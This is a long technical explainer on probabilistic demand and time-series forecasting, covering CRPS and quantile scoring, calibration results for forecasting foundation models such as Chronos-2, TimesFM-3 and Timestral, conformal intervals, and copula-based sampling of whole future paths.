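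The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids both problems. One formula for it is

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, and without it the best forecast would put all its probability on the median. For a point forecast there is no spread, and the CRPS is simply the absolute error, in the same units as demand.

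If the shop sells 3, the average distance from the forecast to the outcome is 0.40×3 + 0.20×2 + 0.15×1 + 0.10×0 + 0.10×2 + 0.05×7 = 2.30. Two independent draws from the table differ by 2.32 on average. The CRPS subtracts half of that difference, so it is 2.30 − 1.16 = 1.14.

Another formula links the score to quantiles:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ (pinball loss of the q-quantile at level q) dq.

For a sale of 3, the pinball losses integrate to 0.57, and doubling this gives 1.14 again. The CRPS thus scores a distribution as a complete set of quantile forecasts, with every level weighted equally.

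A third formula shows why the score is proper. For every threshold z, the forecast includes a probability F(z) that demand will be z or less, and the CRPS adds up the squared errors of these probabilities over all thresholds. If demand really follows a distribution G, the expected CRPS of the forecast F is

∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz + ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz.

The first part doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only if F equals G.

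If the light switch table is true, its expected CRPS is 1.16. The best single number, the median, has an expected absolute error of 1.60, so forecasting the full distribution improves the expected score by 0.44. One day's score is little evidence of forecast quality, since it is 0.44 after a one-unit day and 7.04 after a ten-unit day, though the forecast was perfect both times. The forecaster who gets the builder's call has a lower expected CRPS of 1.05, which reflects the extra information that the calibration checks above could not detect.

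### What nine quantiles leave out

Many models output only a few quantiles, so testers approximate the integral by averaging the pinball loss over a short list of levels, often 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. They usually scale the loss so that they can combine series of different sizes. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three public benchmarks that use quantile losses this way: GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME.

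Errors beyond the outermost levels therefore don't affect the score. For the light switch, the nine quantiles are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Twice their average pinball loss is 1.27 in expectation, and it stays at 1.27 if the forecaster gets the highest-selling 5% of days badly wrong:

| Forecast for the top 5% of days | Expected CRPS | Expected nine-level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units (true) | 1.16 | 1.27 |
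| 5 units | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| 90 units | 1.36 | 1.27 |

The second row matters even for people who compute the full CRPS, because a forecast can get the tail wrong and still score well. Ruling out ten-unit days worsens the CRPS by only about 1%, because the error affects a small probability. The negative binomial forecast makes days of ten or more about a third as likely as they are, and its CRPS is less than half of one percent worse. When a decision depends on the tail, a good CRPS is weak evidence that the forecast is good enough. Testers can give more weight to high thresholds in the third formula, or check coverage at the extreme quantiles.

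Averaged quantile losses are also a poor guide to calibration. In Adler and colleagues' comparison of blood glucose forecasts, ARIMA, a standard statistical model, had the lowest loss, 56.3 against 56.6 for the foundation model TiRex. But ARIMA's calibration error was 0.141, against 0.031 for TiRex, and its intervals were about twice as wide.

### Too few samples

When a model produces M samples instead of a formula, the natural way to estimate the CRPS is to replace its two expectations with sample averages. The average distance between samples then includes each sample's distance to itself, which is zero. This multiplies the expected credit for spread by (M − 1)/M and raises the expected score by E|X − X′|/(2M). For the light switch, the increase is 1.16/M.

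The increase is about 0.01 with 100 samples but 0.58 with two, which is enough to reverse a ranking. A forecaster who draws two samples from the true table has an expected score of 1.74, which is worse than the 1.60 scored by a forecaster who always submits the pair (1, 1), with no spread.

In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, Ferro calculated how strongly the ordinary sample score rewards samples that are too narrow when the outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the score is best for a forecaster whose samples have a standard deviation of 0.38 if there are two of them, 0.63 if there are four and 0.79 if there are eight.

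The remedy is the fair CRPS, which divides the sum of distances between samples by M(M − 1) instead of M²:

(1/M) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The expected value of the fair CRPS equals the CRPS of the distribution that the samples came from, for any M of at least two. The honest forecaster in the example now averages 1.16, which is still better than the 1.60 for the pair (1, 1). Model developers use the fair CRPS for training, when samples take a lot of computation to generate. Yao and colleagues, for instance, trained their model on the fair CRPS of eight sample paths at a time.

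The correction assumes that the samples are independent. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) shows what can happen when they aren't. It studies methods that adjust each weather forecast in a set using the others. In an idealised case, the forecasts are already reliable before adjustment. With five forecasts and a predictable signal that varies as much as the noise, the paper's formulas imply that minimising the fair CRPS increases each forecast's distance from the set's average by 56%. The score improves, but the forecasts become too spread out. A neural network that shared information between forecasts had a similar problem with real temperature data. Roberts's alternative adjusted each forecast separately, and it improved or maintained reliability whether it was trained on three forecasts or nine.

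The fair version isn't always the right one. The *Ensemble forecasts* page of scoringrules, a software package for scoring forecasts, notes that a decision-maker usually has only the samples and not the distribution behind them, so the package scores the samples themselves by default. For example, a shop that will plan from ten samples should care how good those ten are.

Both versions judge one future step at a time. Whole paths need other measures, such as the energy and variogram scores.

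### Are the foundation models calibrated?

Adler and colleagues tested five time-series foundation models without further training: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. The baselines were ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network that the researchers trained on each dataset. The six datasets were hourly counts of online reviews, daily retail sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime reports and monthly patent filings, and most forecasts ran 64 steps ahead. The calibration errors on three of them were:

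| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Retail sales | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Patents | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

Every model did poorly on the Patents dataset. On the other five, every foundation model was better calibrated than both baselines, and the foundation models showed no consistent tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

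The comparison probably overstates the foundation models' advantage over ARIMA. When the researchers ran ARIMA on pure random noise, where it should be almost perfectly calibrated, its calibration error was 0.122 and its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been. Something in the baseline's set-up seems to have widened them. The training data for two of the foundation models also included the retail data. The foundation models' low errors are therefore more informative than their margin over ARIMA.

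Longer forecasts were worse. Models that predicted 256 steps by feeding their own predictions back in as data were consistently overconfident, and the fewer steps they predicted at a time, the more overconfident they were.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test of 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, with calibration error measured in three ways. The loosest measure pools all future steps, so intervals that are too wide at one step can offset intervals that are too narrow at another. A stricter measure computes the error at each step and then averages. The strictest also groups forecasts by the predicted value of the quantile, so errors on high forecasts can't cancel errors on low ones.

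| Model | Pooled | Step by step | Also by predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

The numbers cannot fall from left to right, and the researchers estimate that noise accounts for roughly half or more of the last increase. But some of the hidden errors are large. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion, 29% of the actual speeds were above its 0.9 quantile. In both cases the forecasts were too extreme at times when a manager would be relying on them. Sundial, which produces sample paths, was consistently overconfident, and its 80% intervals contained only 40% of the outcomes. Drawing 500 samples instead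 of 100 hardly changed its errors.

Forecasters can correct some miscalibration without retraining the model. If only 80% of past outcomes fell at or below a model's 0.9 quantile, they can relabel it as the 0.8 quantile. The researchers fitted such a correction on the earliest 20% of the forecasts and tested it on the rest. It cut the pooled error by 37% on average, but the step-by-step error by only 19% and the strictest error by 15%. One set of new labels moves every forecast in the same direction, so it can't fix a model whose intervals are too wide at one step and too narrow at another. The step-by-step error still fell for 62% of the model-dataset pairs. In one good case, the share of later outcomes inside Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily Seattle traffic rose from 77% to 91%.

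An average coverage error that looks small can be serious in the tails. For Chronos-2 and Moirai-Base, the average error at the 0.01 quantile was 0.010, smaller than in the middle of the distribution. But that is as large as the probability itself, so outcomes could be falling below that quantile twice as often as forecast. Outcomes fell below Sundial's 0.01 quantile roughly 15% of the time. Correcting the nine central levels doesn't reliably reduce errors in the tails. Extending isotonic recalibration, the most common correction, from those levels to the 0.01 quantile raised the average error there from 0.077 to 0.103.

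## How do forecasting models produce a distribution for each future step?

Forecasters can make a point forecast and add a spread based on past errors, or they can train a model to output the distribution directly. The first approach is older and needs little data. Most recent research follows the second, and the leading models now output a short list of quantiles for each future step.

### Simulating from past errors

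Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level and uses it as the forecast. After each day, it adjusts this estimate by a fraction α of the latest error. The forecaster usually picks the α that would have given the smallest squared errors in past one-day-ahead forecasts.

Suppose the light switch's level is now 1.8 and α is 0.1. To get a distribution, the forecaster draws one of the past errors at random and adds it to tomorrow's forecast of 1.8. An error of 8.2, from a day when ten units sold, gives simulated sales of 10. The level then rises to 1.8 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 2.62, which becomes the forecast for the day after, and the forecaster draws another error. Seven draws make one simulated week. After several thousand simulated weeks, the sales for each day approximate that day's marginal distribution. The variance grows slowly with the horizon, from 5.96 on the first day to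 6.32 on the seventh, because the future level is uncertain.

This assumes that future errors will look like past ones, whatever the level. The assumption soon fails for the light switch. If the forecaster draws the error of a no-sale day, −1.8, twice in a row, simulated sales are 0 on the first day and −0.18 on the second, but sales can't be negative. Errors on the data used to fit the model also tend to be smaller than errors on new data, which makes the simulated distributions too narrow.

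Many forecasters skip the simulation and assume that errors follow a normal distribution, so they only need to estimate its variance. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared classical models of this kind with foundation models on 7,200 simulated series. In some series, 70% of the way through the history, the level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The jump inflated the estimated variance so much that the classical models' 80% intervals contained at least 97% of the outcomes.

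They also simulated a product that sells on 30% of days. The simplest method, which uses the distribution of past sales as the forecast, did best or nearly so. Its average pinball loss over nine quantiles was 0.28 to 0.31, depending on the length of the history, compared with 0.34 to 0.38 for the classical models, whose normal distributions gave some probability to negative sales. The simulated days were independent of one another, which is the best case for the simplest method.

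### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also builds an interval from past errors, but it has a coverage guarantee and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It has no training loss of its own and works with any point forecast.

Suppose the shop always forecasts 1.8, a number chosen from older data, and then records 19 more days of sales. It sells nothing on eight days, 1 on four, 2 on three, 3 on two, 5 on one and 10 on one. In increasing order, the absolute errors are 0.2 (three times), 0.8 (four times), 1.2 (twice), 1.8 (eight times), 3.2 and 8.2. For a 90% interval, the forecaster adds one to the number of errors and multiplies by 0.9, rounding up if the result isn't whole. Here that gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the forecaster takes the 18th smallest error, which is 3.2. The interval is 1.8 ± 3.2, or 0 to 5 after the shop drops the negative values.

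The guarantee holds if the 19 recorded days and tomorrow are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 days is equally likely. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the 20 errors. The chance that it is among the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 90%, and ties can only raise that chance.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 19 days the shop might have recorded, so it doesn't hold for every set. If demand follows the usual table, about 20% of sets would include at most one day with sales of 5 or more. The interval would then stop at 3.6 and contain only 85% of future demand. In 56% of sets it would contain 95%, as here, and in 25% it would contain everything. The average is 94%, above the guaranteed 90% because of the ties. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each kind of day, so the interval could be too wide on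 weekdays and too narrow on Saturdays. The number of past errors limits the coverage that can be guaranteed. With 19 errors, the widest interval guarantees 95%, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 errors.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a time series because the order usually matters. Suppose the shop forecasts 0.85 and collects its errors during a quiet period, when sales range from 0 to 3. Its 90% interval will usually run from 0 to 3. If a builder then opens a yard nearby and demand follows the busy table, that interval will contain only 70% of outcomes.

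Using only recent errors helps, though it leaves fewer of them. Another remedy is to adjust the target level after every outcome. The shop might raise the level by 4.5 percentage points after each miss and lower it by 0.5 after each hit. If misses kept coming more often than one day in ten, the level would rise until the interval covered everything, so the long-run miss rate has to settle near 10%. This guarantee holds even when the data change, but it is weaker, because intervals that are too narrow one month and too wide the next can also average 90% coverage.

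### Training a network to output the distribution

A neural network can learn from thousands of related series at once, and it can predict a different shape of distribution for each day. Three kinds of output are common.

One approach is to output the parameters of a chosen family of distributions. DeepAR, which David Salinas and three colleagues published in 2020, is the best-known early example. At each step, the network takes the history as input and outputs the mean and spread of a distribution such as the normal or negative binomial. Training minimises the log score of the values that occurred. To forecast further ahead, the model draws a value from the distribution, treats it as if it had occurred, and moves on to the next step.

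The weakness of this approach is that the forecast can only take shapes that the chosen family allows. The true light switch table has an average log score of 1.58, while the negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance has 1.82. More data won't close most of this gap, because no negative binomial has the table's shape. Some early foundation models use more flexible families. *ProbTS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of forecasting models, lists Lag-Llama, which uses a Student's t distribution with heavier tails than the normal, and Moirai, which uses a mixture of several families.

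The second kind of output is a probability for each of many value bins. The first version of Chronos, which Amazon researchers released in 2024, rescaled each series and sorted its values into a fixed set of bins, similar to a language model's fixed vocabulary. The network predicted the probability of each bin for the next value, and training minimised the log score of the correct bin. With one bin per unit, such a model could reproduce the light switch table exactly.

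But the log score depends only on the probability given to the correct bin. If the shop sells 10, a forecast that put most of its probability on 9 scores the same as one that put most of it on 0, provided both gave 10 the same probability. The bins also cover a limited range, so the forecast can't go beyond the last one. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of Chronos acknowledged its difficulty with trends that grow without limit.

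The third kind is a set of quantiles, trained on pinball loss. For the 0.9 quantile, this loss pushes the output up with a weight of 0.9 when the actual value is above it and down with a weight of 0.1 when the value is below. These pushes balance on average at the 0.9 quantile, where the expected pinball loss is lowest.

Unlike the log score, this loss accounts for how far the forecast is from the outcome. However, training teaches the network nothing about the tails of the distribution beyond the outermost quantile levels. The predicted quantiles can also cross, with the 0.8 quantile above the 0.9, unless the developers design the output to prevent it.

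In a foundation model, the width of the forecast also depends heavily on the training data. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of models from the French company Mistral, explains why. A network trained on many different series learns, in effect, to average over the processes that could have produced the history it sees, and the training data supply the candidates. If those data contain too much unpredictable variation, the forecasts will be too wide even for regular series. If they contain too little, the model will be overconfident.

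### From sampling to direct quantiles

DeepAR and the first version of Chronos generate forecasts one step at a time. To forecast a week of daily values from 100 sample paths, such a model makes 700 draws. This is slow, and a bad draw early in a path affects every later step in it. Zhang and colleagues found that foundation models working this way tended to do well over short horizons, but their advantage often shrank significantly over long ones.

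Amazon's next model, Chronos-Bolt, dropped the sampling. It groups the history into patches, or short runs of consecutive values, and outputs quantiles for many future steps at once. Amazon reported that it was up to 250 times faster than original Chronos models of the same size, with about 5% lower error. Chronos-2 followed in October 2025. It still outputs quantiles, but it can also forecast several related series together and use covariates (other inputs that may help, such as prices or holidays). In one comparison, *Chronos-2* (2025) measures how much each model reduces error relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season. Chronos-2 reduced error by 46.6%, Chronos-Bolt by 39.3%, an automatic version of ARIMA by 30.4% and DeepAR by 29.9%. The intervals around these figures are wide (36% to 56% for Chronos-2), so the ordering of the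 top few models is less certain than it looks.

One way to teach a model to forecast far ahead in one pass is to hide several consecutive patches of a training series and train it to predict them. The hidden patches then can't serve as history for forecasts later in the same series. Timestral gives each patch two representations, one holding the observed values and one marking a place to be forecast, so training on long horizons doesn't remove any history.

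Timestral's largest model can forecast up to 1,024 steps in a single pass. For longer horizons, it treats its own medians as observed values and continues from there. This ignores the uncertainty about the earlier steps, so the later distributions could easily be too narrow. A 96-step forecast takes 113 milliseconds on eight threads of a server processor according to the technical report, and 140 milliseconds according to Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026).

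Direct output gives each step's marginal distribution but no information about how the steps depend on one another. For this reason, some developers still train models, including PathFM, to produce whole paths.

### The leading models in late 2026

Three public benchmarks dominate comparisons of these models. GIFT-Eval has 97 test configurations, each of which combines one dataset with one sampling frequency and horizon. TIME has 98, and fev-bench has 100 tasks, 42 of which include covariates. All three score the distribution and the point forecast separately. They score the point forecast by mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides its average absolute error by that of a naive rule on the historical data.

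The table gives results that Petralia and colleagues collected as of October 15, 2026. For GIFT-Eval and TIME, the scores are relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so a CRPS of 0.4460 is 55% lower than the baseline's. For fev-bench, the scores are percentage reductions in error, first in quantile loss and then in MASE.

| Model | Developer and release | GIFT-Eval: CRPS / MASE | TIME: CRPS / MASE | fev-bench: quantile / point |
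|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | Mistral, October 2026 | 0.4460 / 0.6575 | 0.5223 / 0.6262 | 50.4% / 39.5% |
| t0-gamma | The Forecasting Company, 2026 | 0.4520 / 0.6608 | 0.5340 / 0.6370 | 49.4% / 38.0% |
| TimesFM-3 | Google, August 2026 | 0.4557 / 0.6668 | 0.5363 / 0.6398 | 49.0% / 37.8% |
| PatchTST-FM-r2 | IBM, September 2026 | 0.4672 / 0.6846 | – | – |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company, September 2026 | 0.4738 / 0.6865 | 0.5551 / 0.6647 | 46.7% / 34.9% |
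| Chronos-2 | Amazon, October 2025 | 0.4854 / 0.6978 | 0.5563 / 0.6620 | 47.3% / 35.5% |

Timestral outputs 21 quantiles for each step, from 0.01 to 0.99, and builds them outwards from the median so that they can't cross. TimesFM-3 outputs nine, from 0.1 to 0.9, and uses the median as its point forecast. Its widest interval is therefore an 80% one, and it doesn't output the 0.99 quantile that some users need. The first version of IBM's model outputs 99 quantiles, according to the *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card*. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) reports a test on hourly electricity prices in Texas, where t0-beta's point error was 39% lower than the error from repeating the latest complete day's prices. Its 80% intervals contained 75% of the prices, and the company says that extreme spikes remain difficult to forecast.

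Mistral ranks Timestral first among foundation models on all three benchmarks. The ranking leaves out systems that combine several models or adapt to each dataset. Timestral's lead on GIFT-Eval is small, with a CRPS 1.3% lower than t0-gamma's.

A benchmark can't reliably detect a difference that small. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) estimates that GIFT-Eval can only separate models at least about 6.8 rank places apart, while the median gap between neighbours is 0.91. One reason is that its 97 configurations come from only 28 datasets, and results on configurations of the same dataset are correlated. Timestral's lead on several benchmarks is stronger evidence for it. On IND-Eval, a separate set of 187 industrial tasks, its error was about 7% lower than t0-gamma's.

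Another problem is that the test data may have been in the models' training data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models had never appeared in any model's training data. They generated their own series to avoid this. Across 36 combinations of generating process and history length, TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 and automatic ARIMA in 10. In its worst case, TimesFM-3's error was 1.31 times that of the best method, compared with 2.22 times for automatic ARIMA and between 2.18 and 3.06 times for the four older foundation models.

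The classical model, automatic ARIMA, still had 21% to 24% lower error than TimesFM-3 on strongly seasonal series with at least four full cycles of history. With only two cycles, ARIMA didn't fit a seasonal pattern, and TimesFM-3 was far more accurate.

TimesFM-3's 80% intervals had good coverage on average, between 80% and 83% for each history length. But coverage in individual combinations ranged from 58% to 92%, so a shop can't tell from the average what coverage it will get.

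### Does predicting the distribution cost point accuracy?

There is little reason in theory to expect that training a network on many quantiles makes its median forecast much less accurate. Pinball loss at level 0.5 is half the absolute error, so a network trained on 21 quantiles, including the median, already has the usual point loss as one of its 21 terms. Accuracy could fall if a small network had to use some of its limited capacity to fit the tails.

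Benchmarks show little sign of a trade-off between accurate point forecasts and accurate distributions. Of the 32 models with both scores on GIFT-Eval in Mistral's comparison, the same three lead in the same order on CRPS and MASE. The main exception is Falcon-2.0, which ranks fourth on MASE but only 21st on CRPS, so a good central forecast doesn't ensure a good distribution. No model ranks more than six places higher on CRPS than on MASE, and a gap of six is within the benchmark's margin of noise. However, these models differ in size, design and training data. A cleaner test would train the same network twice, once on all the quantiles and once on the median alone.

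Older models did show a trade-off, though it had more to do with the forecast horizon. In *ProbTS*, Zhang and colleagues compared networks designed for long-range point forecasts with networks designed to generate short-range distributions. Each group lost much of its advantage outside its usual setting. The networks designed to generate distributions got much worse over long horizons, even on CRPS, where they are supposed to be strong.

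Having the distribution can also improve the point forecast if the user needs something other than the median. On the intermittent product in Ebrahim and colleagues' study, TimesFM-3 did well on absolute error because its median was near zero. A forecast of zero every day did even better, but stocking to either forecast would leave a shop constantly out of stock. Replacing the median with the average of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles, which required no retraining, removed nearly all of the bias. It also reduced the squared-error measure from 0.77–0.81 to 0.69–0.76, about as good as methods designed for such products. The average can still be too low because the nine quantiles leave out the top of the distribution. For the light switch, it is 1.33, while the true mean is 1.8.

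### Simple patterns that the models miss

Average scores over thousands of series can hide failures on easy ones. To look for such failures, Ghoroghchian and colleagues built SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 kinds of artificial series, some as simple as a straight line, a repeating wave or steady exponential growth. They tested three models that can use covariates: Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, from the software company Datadog.

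All three underestimated exponential growth, and their forecasts leaned towards the historical average even when the series was clearly moving away from it. On trending and periodic series, the true values varied about twice as much along their path as the forecasts did.

The worst results came from tests with leading indicators, where the model also received an exact copy of the target series, shifted to show the target's future values. A model that used this copy could forecast almost perfectly. Without the indicator, Chronos-2's error on a random walk (a series that moves up or down at random from its last value) was 1.02 times the error from repeating the last value. With the indicator, it was 0.98 times.

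Chronos-2 can learn to use such an indicator. Further training on these tasks alone cut its percentage error by 17%. But training on the whole set of tasks brought only small gains, and the model still used the indicators poorly. The researchers suspect that the model's design limits how many basic patterns it can handle at once, but say longer training might help.

They also tested the models on real data from two gauges on the Delaware River, about 100 miles apart, where changes in water level take roughly 14 hours to travel from one to the other. Adding data from the other gauge cut the error of DLinear, a linear model with just 840 parameters, by 24%, and that of Chronos-2 by 6%. The final errors were almost the same, 6.69 and 6.74, because Chronos-2 had started from a better forecast. In an artificial but very clear test, the researchers gave both models the future price of Nvidia shares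 as a covariate. DLinear's error fell by 62%, while Chronos-2's again fell by only 6%.

The study didn't include TimesFM-3, t0-beta or Timestral, so the newest models may do better. But when Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as a covariate on seasonal series, its error rose in seven of eight cases, which suggests that the problem hasn't gone away entirely.

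## When are whole future paths needed, and how are they sampled?

A shop that reorders once a week needs the distribution of the week's total sales, which can't be calculated from just the separate daily distributions that most leading models output.

### Seven days and one total

Suppose a fast-selling product has the same forecast for each of the next seven days, a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The expected total is 700 however the days are related, because means always add up. The spread of the total depends on how the days move together:

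| Relation between the days | Standard deviation of the total | 0.95 quantile of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52.9 | 787 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, 0.25 two days apart, and so on | 82.5 | 836 |
| All seven move together | 140 | 930 |

The variance of the total is the sum of the seven daily variances and all the covariances between days. If the days are independent, the covariances are zero and the variance is 7 × 400 = 2,800. If the days are perfectly correlated, every covariance is also 400 and the variance is 49 × 400 = 19,600.

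A manager who adds up the seven daily 0.95 quantiles, which are 132.9 each, also gets 930. This in effect assumes that a high Monday guarantees an equally high Tuesday. If the days were independent, the total would exceed 930 in fewer than one week in 100,000. Stock control and multi-day measures of financial risk both depend on such totals.

Stronger correlation between days lowers some risks. For the light switch, the chance of at least one ten-unit day next week is 35% if two such days never fall in the same week, 30% if the days are independent, and 5% if every day has the same sales. The daily table is the same in all three cases, so we can only tell from it that the chance is between 5% and 35%.

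### What the marginals leave open

The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution splits into its marginals and a copula, which describes only the dependence:

F(y₁, …, y_h) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_h(y_h)).

Each F_k(y_k) is the rank of day k's outcome within that day's distribution, a number between 0 and 1. The copula C is the joint distribution of those ranks. A rank of 0.9 on Monday means Monday was unusually busy, and the copula determines how likely Tuesday is to have a similarly high rank.

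Perez-Diaz and colleagues use the theorem to prove that marginals don't determine the probabilities of events that depend on several steps, because infinitely many copulas fit the same marginals. Their proof relies on two extremes, which two of the normal days above can illustrate. If Tuesday's rank always equals Monday's, the 0.95 quantile of the two-day total is 266. If Tuesday's rank is always one minus Monday's, an equally low Tuesday follows every high Monday, and the total is always 200.

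### Which questions need paths

Perez-Diaz and colleagues sort forecasting tasks into six kinds and work out which form of forecast each one needs:

| Task | Example | Least detailed forecast that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for each step | The likely range of sales on Thursday | Quantiles |
| Band for the whole period | A range that holds on all seven days | Paths |
| Probability of an event over the period | The chance that a week's deliveries exceed a warehouse's space | Paths |
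| Threshold crossing and persistence | When a machine's vibration will first pass its safety limit | Paths |
| Total over a period | Sales in a holiday week | Daily means for the expected total, paths for its distribution |
| Scenarios | Plausible passenger loads for testing a metro line | Paths |

A forecaster who has only quantiles or parametric distributions for each time step can still answer questions that need whole paths, but must first assume how the steps depend on each other.

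A 95% band for the week should contain all seven days with 95% probability. Each normal day has a 95% interval of 60.8 to 139.2. The chance that all seven days stay inside their intervals is 95% if the days move together perfectly, but only 70% if they are independent. A forecaster who doesn't know the dependence can ensure at least 95% coverage by using 99.3% intervals, which run from about 46 to 154. A forecaster who has sampled paths can get a narrower band by finding the largest absolute deviation from the daily mean in each path and using the 0.95 quantile of those deviations as the half-width.

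The chance of a run of high values is even more sensitive to dependence between days. The chance that sales exceed 120 on three given consecutive days is 0.4% if the days are independent and 16% if they move together perfectly. In most real series, neighbouring values are positively correlated, so assuming independence makes long runs of high values seem much rarer than they are.

Daily means add up to the mean of the weekly total, but other summaries, such as medians, generally don't add up this way. The seven daily medians for the light switch sum to 7, while expected weekly sales are 12.6. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend step-by-step scores such as the CRPS for judging forecasts of totals, but this is right only when the forecast is of the expected total. The three weeks in the first table have identical daily distributions, so scoring each day separately can't distinguish them.

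Their survey lists 53 models published up to October 2025, of which 28 output point forecasts, 7 parametric distributions, 7 quantiles and 11 paths. The count for paths is probably too low, since they class DeepAR, for example, as parametric although it can sample paths one step at a time.

### Drawing one step at a time

The oldest way to get a path is autoregressive sampling, which draws one day's value and adds it to the history before forecasting the next day. DeepAR, the first Chronos and the exponential smoothing simulation all do this. The chain rule of probability factors the joint distribution into p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) and so on, so if every one-step distribution is right, the paths have the right joint distribution.

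Small errors in the one-step distributions build up along the path. A model that forecasts each day 1% too high relative to the day before will be about 35% too high after 30 days. Training usually makes the problem worse, because the model is trained on true past values but forecasts from its own earlier output, which may look unlike anything in the training data.

*The Power of Architecture* (2025) compares the two approaches in transformers, the type of neural network behind most foundation models, and finds that forecasting all steps at once is significantly more accurate over long horizons. It attributes the gap to accumulated errors and to the mismatch between training and use. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that feeding forecasts back into the model produces larger errors than using the true values at each step, and that the difference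 grows with the number of steps. Some of that growth is unavoidable, because the true values contain information that no forecaster could have had in advance.

*Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) describes a compromise between step-by-step and all-at-once forecasting, in which the model generates a patch of several steps and feeds it back before generating the next. This takes fewer rounds of feedback than step-by-step forecasting, so less error accumulates.

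Adler and colleagues point out that when a model forecasts in patches but outputs only marginals, the forecaster has to draw the steps within each patch independently. For a series that drifts smoothly, the simulated week would be jagged. The model then has to forecast the following week from this unrealistic history, which shifts the later distributions even if the first week's marginals were perfect.

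### Copula completion

A forecaster can instead run a quantile model once and add the dependence afterwards. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, do this with a Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from correlated normal variables:

1. From the product's history, estimate ρ, the correlation between one day's value and the next.
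2. Draw z₁ from a standard normal distribution. For each later day, set z_k = ρz_{k−1} + √(1 − ρ²) ε_k, where ε_k is a new standard normal draw.
3. Turn each z_k into a rank, u_k = Φ(z_k), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.
4. Set y_k = Q_k(u_k), where Q_k gives the forecast's quantiles for day k.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each path.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the random draws for three days of light switch sales are 1.5, 0.2 and −1. The z values are 1.5, 0.92 and −0.40, which give ranks of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.34. Looking these up in the demand table gives the path (5, 3, 0). With independent days, the same draws would give (5, 1, 0), so the correlation raises the second day's demand because the first day's was high.

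The procedure leaves each day's forecast distribution unchanged, because every z_k is standard normal whatever the value of ρ, and so every rank is uniform between 0 and 1. The normal distribution affects only the dependence between days, so each day's sales can have a distribution of any shape.

Most models give only nine quantiles, so the forecaster has to fill in the rest of the distribution. Baron and colleagues draw straight lines between the known quantiles and let the probability fall off exponentially beyond the outermost ones. These tails are a guess and can be too thin. For the light switch, whose 0.8 quantile is 3 and 0.9 quantile is 5, a standard version of the rule puts the chance of selling ten or more at 1.8%, but the true chance is 5%.

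Meteorologists have long used a method that needs no formula for the copula, the Schaake shuffle, which Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2004) introduced. The forecaster draws several values for each day and then arranges them into paths by copying the order of past data. Suppose the shop has drawn three values for each of three days and picks three past periods from its records:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
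|---|---|---|---|
| Values drawn from the forecast | 0, 1, 5 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 10 |
| Past period A | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Past period B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Past period C | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Path modelled on A | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Path modelled on B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Path modelled on C | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Period A had the highest value on Monday and on Tuesday and the middle value on Wednesday, so its path gets the highest of the values drawn for Monday, the highest for Tuesday and the middle one for Wednesday. In Clark and colleagues' forecasts of temperature and rainfall, this reordering almost entirely recovered the observed correlations between places and between variables, and the persistence over time.

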